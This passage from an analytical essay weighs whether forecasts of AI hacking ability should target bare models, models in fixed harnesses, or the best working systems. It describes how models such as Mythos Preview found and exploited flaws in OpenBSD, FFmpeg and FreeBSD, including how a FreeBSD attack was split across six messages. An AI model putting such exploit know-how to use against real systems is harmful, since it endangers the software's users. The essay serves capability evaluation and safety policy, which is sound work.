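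Heelan did the rest of the system's work himself. Before running o3, he picked a part of the kernel that remote attackers can reach and selected the functions for the model to read. Afterward, he judged its reports. His choice of code mattered a good deal, since o3 did far worse when he gave it more to read.

### Mythos Preview with a one-paragraph prompt

In Anthropic's harness a year later, the model did much of that work. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, started Claude Code with Mythos Preview, and essentially asked it, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test suspected vulnerabilities, and added debugging code when needed. It also ranked the files beforehand and reviewed the reports afterwards. For almost all the vulnerabilities it found, it had no human help after the first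 prompt.

The most serious flaw it found in OpenBSD, which is known for its security, was 27 years old. When one computer sends data to another over TCP, the receiver reports which numbered bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. A report can close a gap or reveal a new one, which the sender adds to the end of the list. If a single report closed the only gap and also revealed a new one, OpenBSD would try to attach the new entry to the one it had just deleted, and the machine would crash.

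OpenBSD compared two 32-bit numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. It checked the end of the reported range but not its start, so an attacker could send a starting number about 2³¹ away from the real data. Both subtractions would then overflow, and OpenBSD would treat the start as both below the gap and above the highest byte received so far, which should be impossible. An attacker could therefore crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP.

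Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. FFmpeg divides each picture into slices and used the number 65,535 to mean that no slice owned a position. A file with 65,536 slices in one picture would give a real slice that number, causing FFmpeg to write outside its memory. Real videos have only a handful of slices per picture, so a fuzzer that alters ordinary files is very unlikely to produce such a file, but a model can find the conflict by reading the code. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn this flaw into an attack.

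The attack on FreeBSD, another operating system, took more ingenuity. Its file-sharing server copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with room for only 96. Two defences that would normally hinder an attack didn't apply to this code. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but only 200 would fit in a message, so Mythos Preview split it across six. The first five messages placed data in the kernel's memory, and the last used that data to add the attacker's key to the list of keys that allow login with full control. Nobody helped the model after the initial request. An independent company later got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

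Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for this kind of vulnerability in the evening and had a complete, working attack by the next morning. The user's expertise seems to have mattered much less here than in Heelan's experiment, where it mattered a lot.

In this harness, Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that a remote attacker could trigger, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. Its working Linux exploits required the attacker to already have an account on the machine, and nearly a dozen of them chained two to four flaws together. It also found a flaw that let a rented virtual machine write to its host's memory, but failed to build a working attack from it.

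### AISLE's case for the system

Fort founded AISLE, the startup that claimed small open models could recognise several of these flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argues more broadly that the lasting advantage in this field lies in the system and the security expertise built into it, and that no single model is best. AISLE builds and operates such a system, so he has a commercial reason to believe this. Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite incentive because they sell models.

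AISLE's record is the best support for his view. Between mid-2025 and April 2026, its system used models from several companies to find more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders have confirmed, in over 30 projects. These include all 12 flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, which is among the most carefully examined programs in the world. AISLE found them without Mythos Preview. But this record, like XBOW's, doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the same models would have found in a simple harness.

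Fort then tested the showcased flaws. He extracted the vulnerable FreeBSD function, gave it to each model with a note that it handled data from the network, and requested an assessment in a single call without tools. All eight models found the overflow, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, recovered the whole chain of reasoning, but Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, labeled the OpenBSD code robust.

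He also tested the models on a function that looks vulnerable but isn't. It puts a visitor's text second in a list of three items, deletes the first item, and then uses the second of the two that remain. That item is a fixed word, so the visitor's text never reaches the database. Some small open models traced this correctly, and some much larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not. This is one exercise from a well-known collection, and I would not rank models by it, but it is some evidence that the biggest model isn't always the best at reading code.

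Somebody had already found the vulnerable code, so the experiments arguably tested whether models could recognize the flaw rather than search for it. Fort accepts that they don't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

Chase Brower made a second objection on X. He gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and repeated it with six models, three times each. They flagged the flawed function in all 18 runs, and the repaired one in 12 of 18. Their answers were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to be "vulnerable" when the code really was. Three of the models flagged both versions every time, so their answers carried no information at all about whether the flaw was there. Most of the models that got the repaired code wrong invented arguments about negative lengths, although the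 length in question can't be negative. (A repaired function is an unusually hard case, since it looks almost the same as the flawed one. Most safe code would raise fewer false alarms.)

### A scan of a whole kernel for under $100

*System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a program of about 1,700 lines that Fort built to answer both objections. It examines every file in a project. A cheap model first writes a short briefing on the file, including where outside data enters and which buffers have a fixed size. A second call looks for flaws. The model then reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, and can search the rest of the code for evidence, before a final call makes the decision on it. The program never runs the code it examines.

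Three of the models appear in both experiments, which makes it possible to compare a single call on one function with the scanner on the whole 1,653-line file:

| Correct answers out of 3 | Single call, flawed code | Single call, repaired code | Scanner, flawed code | Scanner, repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

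GPT-OSS-20b went from useless to fairly good. It missed the flaw in one of three runs but no longer raised a false alarm on the repaired code. Qwen3 32B got worse, and GPT-OSS-120b was already right every time. With only three runs per cell, only GPT-OSS-20b's improvement is large enough to take seriously, and the table doesn't separate the effect of the review rounds from that of seeing the whole file. The results still support part of AISLE's case, because an inexpensive harness removed the fault Brower had pointed out. The size of the benefit also depended on the model.

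Fort then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest model OpenAI offered, on the whole FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours. Model use for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs cost less than $100 in total.

Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, though many were probably wrong. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and several were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file-sharing server confirmed one bug in it. AISLE also reported a memory flaw that seems to have been in the networking code for 26 years. AISLE had an input that triggered the flaw, but FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious it was.

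This is good evidence that a very cheap model can find real flaws in a large project without anyone pointing it to the right function, and it answers the first objection better than I expected. But people and stronger tools still had to do the most difficult part, and the $100 does not cover their time. Nobody knows how many of the unexamined findings were real. Anthropic's set-up, which ran the code and caught crashes with sanitizers, had far higher model costs but needed less help with that part.

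The experiments do not show that the system matters more than the model, because Fort did not run a strong model through the same scanner over the whole kernel for comparison. On an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found earlier, the full GPT-5.4 model succeeded in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 nano succeeded in one of three. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found, and some of the others went undetected by every model. Fort suggests that a thousand adequate detectives who look everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look, but this holds only for flaws that the weaker models have some chance of detecting.

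The scanner shows that a simple system can get useful work out of a weak model, so it does little to support the case for elaborate systems. It has no agents or fuzzers, and its most laborious part seems to have been the code that handles the model's badly formatted answers. Fort also correctly points out that Anthropic's results came from a system too.

Fort largely concedes the point about building attacks. He thinks this is probably where small models fall behind, though he expects the gap to narrow if they have tools. When given the details of FreeBSD's defences, the small models could discuss which techniques would work, and some proposed ways to fit the attack into the available space. None thought of splitting it across several messages, and nobody tested the alternatives they proposed.

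### Has the pipelines' advantage shrunk?

The advantage of an elaborate pipeline over a simple agent in finding flaws has probably shrunk. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro needed specialised tools and a person to filter the starting points before it found one flaw in SQLite. In 2026, Mythos Preview found flaws in much the same kind of software with a general coding agent and a short prompt. On XBOW's web tasks, GPT-5 in a plain harness also scored close to a system with separate agents for planning, attacking and validating.

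Smaller open models may be following the leading commercial ones. In *To the Frontier and Back Again*, McIntosh (2026) describes starting with an empty folder and a goal, and reaching a confirmed Windows zero-day in 76 minutes with leading commercial models and some human help. He then repeated the hunt with open models on local hardware. One of them, GLM, found the flaw unaided, and most of the others needed a nudge. McIntosh already knew what there was to find, which made his nudges more useful than those of someone who didn't. Quarkslab, a French security company, still sides with AISLE. In *From AI Agents to RCE*, Lair (2026) credits the company's custom harness, rather than the model, with finding flaws in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP that could be chained into a full attack. A researcher also guided that process and checked the findings.

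Systems with tools and outside checks still outperform a bare language model. Every 2026 result with large numbers of confirmed memory flaws involved running the code. Fuzzers also still find flaws that models miss. Between April and September 2026, Google ran both Big Sleep and Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, on new code in V8. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) counts 45 vulnerabilities from Big Sleep's 441 reports and 37 from Fuzzilli's 316, after excluding duplicates, intended behaviour and anything that had not led to a fix.

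Only 25% of these vulnerabilities overlapped. Groß thought the method understated the overlap, and separate experiments with vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put it at about 60%. At either figure, a system with both tools would have found considerably more than Big Sleep alone. In DARPA's final, fuzzing without a language model could find more than half of the planted flaws. The models' share has therefore grown since then, although V8 is a different target with an unusually good fuzzer. Neither of Google's tools was set up to minimise cost, so Groß could not compare their cost per vulnerability.

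Models have also begun to build the system around them, which makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the system's. When engineers from Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a testing lab, the model made useful choices about which builds and entry points to test and which candidates to drop. OpenAI reports that the lab took less than a day to set up, and that the engineers would have expected it to take at least several weeks by hand. Buttercup's developers had two years to do comparable work for DARPA's contest. If the model can write most of the surrounding system, a team with a good model no longer needs to start with a good system.

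The pipelines of 2024 and 2025 had little advantage in attacking memory flaws. Big Sleep and the systems in DARPA's final stopped after finding a flaw or causing a crash. Only XBOW routinely built working attacks, and those were on websites. Progress since then has come mainly with new models. Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded by itself, while Mythos Preview often succeeded with a similar setup. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT-5.6 Cyber, one of OpenAI's specialised models, solved 32.1% of the tasks on ExploitGym, and GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5%. The benchmark's makers estimated that only 60 to 70% of the tasks allow an attack at all. If so, GPT-6 Cyber solved roughly 70 to 80% of the tasks that can be solved.

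The set-up around a model still makes some difference when the model is already close to succeeding. GPT-5.5 ran code of its choosing on V8 only when it had OpenAI's own harness, and Opus 4.6 exploited the FreeBSD flaw once people guided it. There is much less evidence that a better set-up lets a model solve problems far beyond its ability. The 948 Linux attacks from OpenAI's pipeline all start from an account on the machine, as do Mythos Preview's, and several thousand scans did not get Mythos Preview past the defences that stop a remote attacker.

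## Choosing between a model, a model with a fixed harness, and the best working system

By 2026, a strong model in an ordinary coding agent could find the kind of flaws that had needed a specialised harness two years earlier. Forecasters still need to specify how a model will be run, because it can't be scored without a setup.

### Three crossing dates

Let *C*(*m*, *h*, *b*) be the score that model *m* gets on some test when it runs inside system *h* with budget *b*, which could be a number of attempts, tokens or dollars. For a chosen threshold *T*, the crossing date is the first day on which any combination that counts scores at least *T*. The forecasting unit determines which combinations count:

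| Forecasting unit | Model *m* | System *h* | Budget *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare language model | any available model | none | fixed |
| Model with a fixed harness | any available model | one harness, named in advance | fixed |
| Best working system | any available model | anything somebody has built | whatever somebody has spent |

Suppose a model reaches the threshold in the fixed harness on 1 March. If that set-up is among the systems counted, the best system must have first reached the threshold on or before that date.

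This is true by definition, but the condition can fail. If a developer tests an unreleased model and the forecast counts only systems that outsiders can use, the evaluation could come first. The argument also doesn't show whether the bare model or the model with a fixed harness would come first, because a harness can lower a score. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, scored slightly lower with Naptime's tools than without them on memory corruption tests when allowed a single attempt.

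The argument holds whether the gap is a day or three years, so it is a reason to prefer forecasts about systems only if the gap is usually long enough to matter.

### From points to months

Suppose the best model in a plain harness scores 40 points on 1 January, and new models raise that score by 30 points a year. The plain harness reaches a threshold of 70 after twelve months. A better system adds 15 points to any model, so it starts at 55 and reaches the threshold after six months. In general, a system that adds *g* points reaches the threshold *g*/*r* years earlier when scores rise by *r* points a year. If scores rose by 60 points a year and the better system still added 15 points, it would reach the threshold only three months earlier, so faster progress in models shortens its lead.

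The advantage may also shrink. If the better system solves a quarter of the tasks that the plain harness fails, its advantage is 15 points when the plain score is 40, but only 10 when the plain score is 60. In that case, the system reaches 70 after eight months, four months before the plain harness.

Budgets push the other way. An evaluator who wants comparable results keeps the budget fixed, while other people can spend more each year. Suppose rising budgets add 10 points a year to the best system and nothing to the plain harness:

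| What the better system adds | Lead at a threshold of 70 | Lead at a threshold of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| A quarter of the tasks the plain harness fails | 4 months | 1.3 months |
| 15 points, plus 10 a year from a growing budget | 7.5 months | 9.5 months |
| A quarter of the failed tasks, plus 10 a year from a growing budget | 6.5 months | 7.1 months |

In the last row, the harness matters less and less, yet the lead still grows, because the budget does.

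Some measurements fit the case in which a harness adds less as models improve. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI's models on programming tasks in two harnesses, one with only a command line and the other OpenAI's own Codex CLI. Codex CLI raised GPT-5's score by 25 points but GPT-5.4's by only about 4. The small GPT-5.4 nano still gained about 15 points, which brought it close to the full model.

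Other evidence suggests that stronger models gain more from a harness, as GPT-4 Turbo did from Naptime. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that both patterns occur. It says that basic tools bring diminishing returns as models improve, while complex arrangements of agents can bring increasing returns when the model is very capable. The benefit of a given harness probably rises and then falls as models improve, since a model must first become good enough to use it and may later become good enough to do without it.

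The effect of the token budget is clearer. In AISI's simulated network attacks, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and using more tokens took no particular skill. Better models helped too. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate network attack, and Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8.

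Researchers often measure progress by a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a given probability. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and a better set-up multiplies it by *k*, the better set-up is ahead by

*d* × log₂ *k* months

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research organisation, that used 291 security tasks and time estimates from ten professionals. Among models released since 2024, the time horizon, meaning how long a professional would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, had doubled every 5.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus raised the model's budget from two million tokens to ten million. That is an increase of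 about 3.4 times, or 1.8 doublings, which is equivalent to about ten months of progress at the 5.7-month rate.

An evaluator who stopped at two million tokens could thus report an ability ten months after somebody with five times that budget had reached it. The delay is probably shorter for older models, since AISI finds that recent ones benefit most from extra tokens. Even so, a fivefold budget is a very small advantage for a serious attacker.

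### What earlier work says about gains after training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such gains on a single scale. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, including tools, prompts, agent programs and ways of choosing between several answers. For each, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with the technique as one trained with *C*′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

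For example, one team had a small model write 100 solutions to each maths problem and trained a second model to pick the best. Together they beat a much larger model that had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the technique was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training computing. However, each answer took about 200 times as much computing to produce. Most of the techniques reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computing, and some more than twentyfold. Any extra training typically took less than 1% of the computing used for the original training.

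These gains can be converted into months of growth in training compute. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 21 months of growth, and a twentyfold gain equals about 39.

Those leads are almost certainly too long. Training methods also improve, so new models reach a given score sooner than growth in computing alone would suggest. The measure also gives very large values where extra training hardly helps. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one set of training data helped as much as multiplying training compute by 5 on one maths benchmark and by 1,700 on another. They expect diminishing returns from combining techniques, but had too little data to measure this.

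Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the biggest difficulty for security work. A raw model can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of extra training would let it match an agent on tasks that require either, and the ratio is meaningless there. Their survey is good evidence that cheap improvements after training can be large, but it can't be used to estimate a number of months for a vulnerability-finding pipeline.

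Nobody seems to know how fast such gains grow, either. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a write-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to extend the survey into a trend. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments were needed, especially on how well different techniques combine.

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, were more confident that systems would stay ahead. They define a compound AI system as one that uses several interacting components, such as repeated model calls, search engines or other tools. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of the problems in a coding contest. Tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, while a system that generates many solutions and tests them might reach 80%. They cite DeepMind's AlphaCode as a real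 system of this type. Engineers can also revise a system much faster than train a new model, and can spend more on a task when the answer is worth more.

Zaharia and colleagues predicted that compound systems would remain the best way to get results even as models improved. This has held up for finding vulnerabilities, since the most productive efforts of 2026 all run the code they examine. But the definition of a compound system is broad enough to cover both Atlantis, with its three separate bug-finding systems, and a single model with a command line. The prediction could therefore be right even if nobody ever needed an elaborate pipeline again.

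### How two forecasts from 2025 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for a plain harness (low elicitation) and the best public systems (high elicitation), which test two forecasting units unusually directly.

They used two equations. If *x* is a model's release date, *z* its rating on Chatbot Arena (a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer) and *y* its benchmark score, then

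*z* = *cx* + *d*

*y* = σ(*ez* + *f*)

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. They chose the constants *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* to fit past results. For low elicitation, those came from 17 models in one harness, with at most 50 messages and two million tokens per task. For high elicitation, they added the best scores on public leaderboards, nearly all of which came from different systems. The high forecast therefore mixes progress in models with progress in harnesses.

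When work on "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" began, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, in the paper's plain harness and 62.2% in the best public system. The paper predicted that in January 2026 models in the plain harness would score 54% and the best systems 87%.

SWE-bench keeps one leaderboard for systems of any design and another for models that all run in the same minimal harness. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new run of the minimal version because its scores did not come from the AI companies themselves. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 first, with 76.8%. The same model had set a record of 80.9% in Anthropic's own tests in November 2025, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding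 frontrunner*.

| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast for January 2026 | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 54% | 76.8% (February 2026) |
| Best system | 87% | 80.9% (November 2025) |
| Gap | 33 points | about 4 points |

Someone may have built a better system by January, so the true gap could have been wider than 4 points, though it was probably still far smaller than 33.

The forecasts of when scores would reach 90% show the same thing. The forecast of March 2026 for the best systems was close, since insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April. The forecast of January 2028 for the plain harness was at least 16 months too late, since Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% in a minimal harness by 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

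For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Cybench scores of 55% with the plain harness and 66% for the best systems, but Opus 4.5 scored 89% in Anthropic's tests. The forecast's 95% confidence interval for when the best systems would reach 90% ran from April 2026 to April 2029. Opus 4.6, which got a perfect score, came out in February 2026.

Whether the plain-harness forecast was accurate depends on whose scores one accepts. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks AI benchmarks, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in September 2025, the same figure forecast for four months later. Opus 4.5 was a newer and stronger model, but a jump from 55% to 89% in two months looks too large for the model alone to explain. A forecast that specifies only "Cybench" could be judged either right or wrong.

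The coding forecasts probably went wrong because models took over work that harnesses used to do. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length. That training seems to have improved results most with the plain harness, as one would expect if models had begun to do the planning, checking and retrying themselves.

### One question with several answers

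Take the question "When will AI find an exploitable zero-day in widely used software?" Each unit gives a different date, and so does each reading of "exploitable":

| What counts | An unknown flaw that looks exploitable | A working attack on an unknown flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Bare language model | 2025 (o3, Linux kernel) | – |
| Model with a fixed harness | June 2025 or later (CyberGym's agents) | April 2026 (Mythos Preview in Claude Code) |
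| Best working system | October 2024 (Big Sleep, SQLite) | June 2025 (XBOW, if web flaws count) |

The answers range from October 2024 to April 2026. Different readings of "exploitable" can account for half of that range. The CyberGym date holds only if at least one of the 25 zero-days its agents found was exploitable. A bare model can't try out an attack, so it could meet the stricter reading of "exploitable" only if someone else tested what it wrote.

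Each date also depends on a judgement. Heelan picked the kernel code that o3 read, so someone who expects AI to choose where to look would reject the first date. Big Sleep was a model in a harness. If a forecaster in June 2024 had named Naptime as the fixed harness, and Google had used it unchanged on SQLite, the date in the second row would also be October 2024, and there would be no eight-month difference between the two rows.

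The different problem with the best-system row is deciding how much of a system must be AI. The date becomes September 2024 if the forecaster counts the OpenSSL flaw that OSS-Fuzz found using drivers written by a language model. Excluding that flaw requires a rule that still includes Atlantis, whose fuzzers also did much of the searching.

Developers ask a narrower question. Neither the SQLite flaw nor any of the other finds of 2024 would have met OpenAI's High threshold.

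### Comparing the units

A good forecasting unit should follow the hazard, be measurable, allow somebody to settle the forecast, stay comparable over the years and tell a developer when to act. None of the three does all of this:

| | Bare language model | Model with a fixed harness | Best working system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hazard | Poorly | Fairly well for unskilled attackers | Well for skilled ones |
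| Can be measured | Cheaply | Yes | Only from what people disclose |
| Can be settled | Yes | Yes | A "yes" can be, but a "no" can't |
| Stays comparable | Yes | Until the tests become too easy | No |
| Tells a developer when to act | Rarely | Yes, but late without a margin | Often too late |

Testing a model without tools has few advantages besides its low price. Almost anyone who attacks software with AI would let the model run code, and Google's multiple-choice tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro did not show what it could do with a debugger.

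Whether a model with a fixed harness or the best working system tracks the hazard better depends on the attacker. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that in a 2025 study, novices and people with technical backgrounds both found the harder hacking puzzles very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots available that August. By 2026, people with no security expertise could solve all of these puzzles if they could install Claude Code. The hazard from such people rises when a strong model becomes available in an ordinary harness, regardless of what a specialist company can do with its private pipeline. A well-funded intelligence service is more likely to have something close to the best system.

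Goemans and colleagues write that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. This question fits both cases. In the notation above, it means choosing *h* and *b* to match a particular attacker. It is a better question than what the model could do at its limit, because nobody can measure that limit.

Forecasts about the best system are easy to settle once a success is public. Google showed that it had happened by publishing a one-line query that crashes the faulty version of SQLite, which anyone can run. But no amount of searching can rule out an earlier success kept secret, so a public date for the best system is only the latest possible date of the first success.

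Results are comparable only if testers keep the harness and budget the same. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) recalls finding that the best models of June 2025 had a time horizon of six minutes, doubling roughly every five months. Lyptus put the best models of February 2026 at about 3.2 hours. Together, the two figures imply five doublings in eight months, about three times as fast as the trend in either study. This is most likely because the set-ups differed. Peters used single-shot evaluations, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task.

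AISI avoids this problem by giving every model the same simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do. The resulting trend is fairly stable, and the estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model before Mythos Preview is left out. However, AISI has nearly run out of tasks that are hard enough. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, and did so on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

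A fixed harness has a practical advantage for developers because it gives them a result before release, when they can still hold the model back. News of a new best system usually comes from somebody else after release, and the system's capability may not be attributable to any one company. XBOW's alternating agent, for example, used models from both Anthropic and Google.

### The case for forecasting systems

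The argument for making the best working system the unit can be put in four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm from AI hacking depends on what attackers can do with everything available to them, whichever component does the work.
2. Some attackers can get more out of a model than its developer did in testing.
3. The difference gives those attackers a lead long enough to affect decisions about safeguards.
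4. Nobody can correct a forecast about models well enough to allow for that lead.
5. Forecasts of dangerous capability should therefore be about the best working systems.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and there is decent evidence for the second. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code in autumn 2025. They also note that once people know how to build such a system, that knowledge spreads freely, while a company can keep its model on its own servers. Irregular says in *Model Evaluation*, its report on GPT-5.2-Codex, that it might need other harnesses and further elicitation to find the most the model could do in multi-stage attacks.

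Critics can reply that the model is still the real constraint, since well-known systems such as Big Sleep used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model may limit what a system can do, but argue that more people can reach dangerous results as widely available capabilities improve. This is a fair point about the number of attackers, but it doesn't show that systems reach new abilities much earlier than models do.

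The third premise was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The lead in finding unknown flaws was at least eight months, but the gap between a plain harness and a better one on programming tasks has since nearly closed. For attacks on memory flaws, the lead was small from the start. Larger budgets are now the most likely source of a long lead, and studying their effect doesn't require building a new system.

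One practical objection to this conclusion is that the set of possible systems has no boundary, so nobody can list them all or know that they have found the best. A forecaster can narrow the set, for example to publicly documented systems whose search cost less than $100,000. That makes it possible to settle the forecast, but it excludes the most important systems if they are secret.

Secrecy is the more serious difficulty. Google hasn't published Big Sleep's current design, and a government might give its system assets that no outside tester has. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvement "asset gain" and give undisclosed software vulnerabilities as an example of an asset. Public results still establish the latest date by which the ability first appeared, which helps maintainers who need to know whether it exists, but they give no early warning of a system that only an attacker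 has.

Another objection is that models learn to do what once required a harness, as seems to have happened on SWE-bench. If so, a forecast about systems is about an advantage that keeps disappearing. CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, gives this as a reason to watch systems. Developers often build successful techniques from outside their companies into later models, so today's systems can be an early sign of what tomorrow's models will do. This supports treating a new pipeline result as evidence about future models, but it is a weaker reason to forecast systems instead of models, because on this view models will eventually have the same capability.

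The last objection is that developers control only their models. OpenAI can restrict GPT-6 Cyber but not other people's fuzzers. Software maintainers and governments can still act on a forecast about systems, because they have to prepare for more vulnerabilities whichever component finds them.

A developer's control over the ability is also brief. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did about as well on its shorter security tasks as the best models released four months earlier. Lyptus estimated the lag at 5.7 months for the previous version. Competitors may catch up even sooner. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting bugs.

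### A model forecast with a margin

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a forecaster doesn't need to predict the gap exactly. It is enough to allow for the largest gap that is reasonably likely. The developer tests the model in a fixed harness *h*₀ with a fixed budget *b*₀, and adds safeguards when

*C*(*m*, *h*₀, *b*₀) ≥ *T* − δ

Here, δ is a margin for what better systems and larger budgets might add while people are using the model. Davidson and colleagues proposed the same idea in 2023 under the name "safety buffer". Their example was Anthropic's policy of that year, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

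In the worked example, a better system adds 15 points today, so the developer should act at 55 instead of 70. If larger budgets will add another 10 points a year and the model will stay in use for two years, the margin rises to 35 points, so the developer should act at 35. A developer can shorten that period by withdrawing the model or changing its safeguards. It can't do so once people have downloaded the model, so an open model needs a margin that covers improvements for as long as anyone might use it.

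Goemans and colleagues think the effect of larger budgets is the most promising part to forecast, because researchers are finding regular relationships between computing and performance. Lyptus' measurements give a rough size for this effect. If the dangerous level is a ten-hour task and attackers can pay for ten million tokens, the warning threshold for a test with two million tokens should be a task of about three hours. The effect of better harnesses is harder to extrapolate, but a developer can measure the current gap by running the best public system with the same model. Neither method covers secret assets, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that anyone can establish even their present effect.

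The developer would have to measure the margin again for each new model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 29 points from the best public system on SWE-bench Verified, while Opus 4.5 seems to have gained only about 4 from a better set-up. A developer who kept using the old margin would have restricted models far too early. In a hacking evaluation, the old margin could instead be too small if the budget grew quickly, and the developer would then restrict models too late.

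A margin also can't fix a test that measures the wrong skill, such as the multiple-choice questions on which Gemini 1.5 Pro scored near chance. Any margin wide enough to turn that score into a warning would have flagged a model that guessed every answer.
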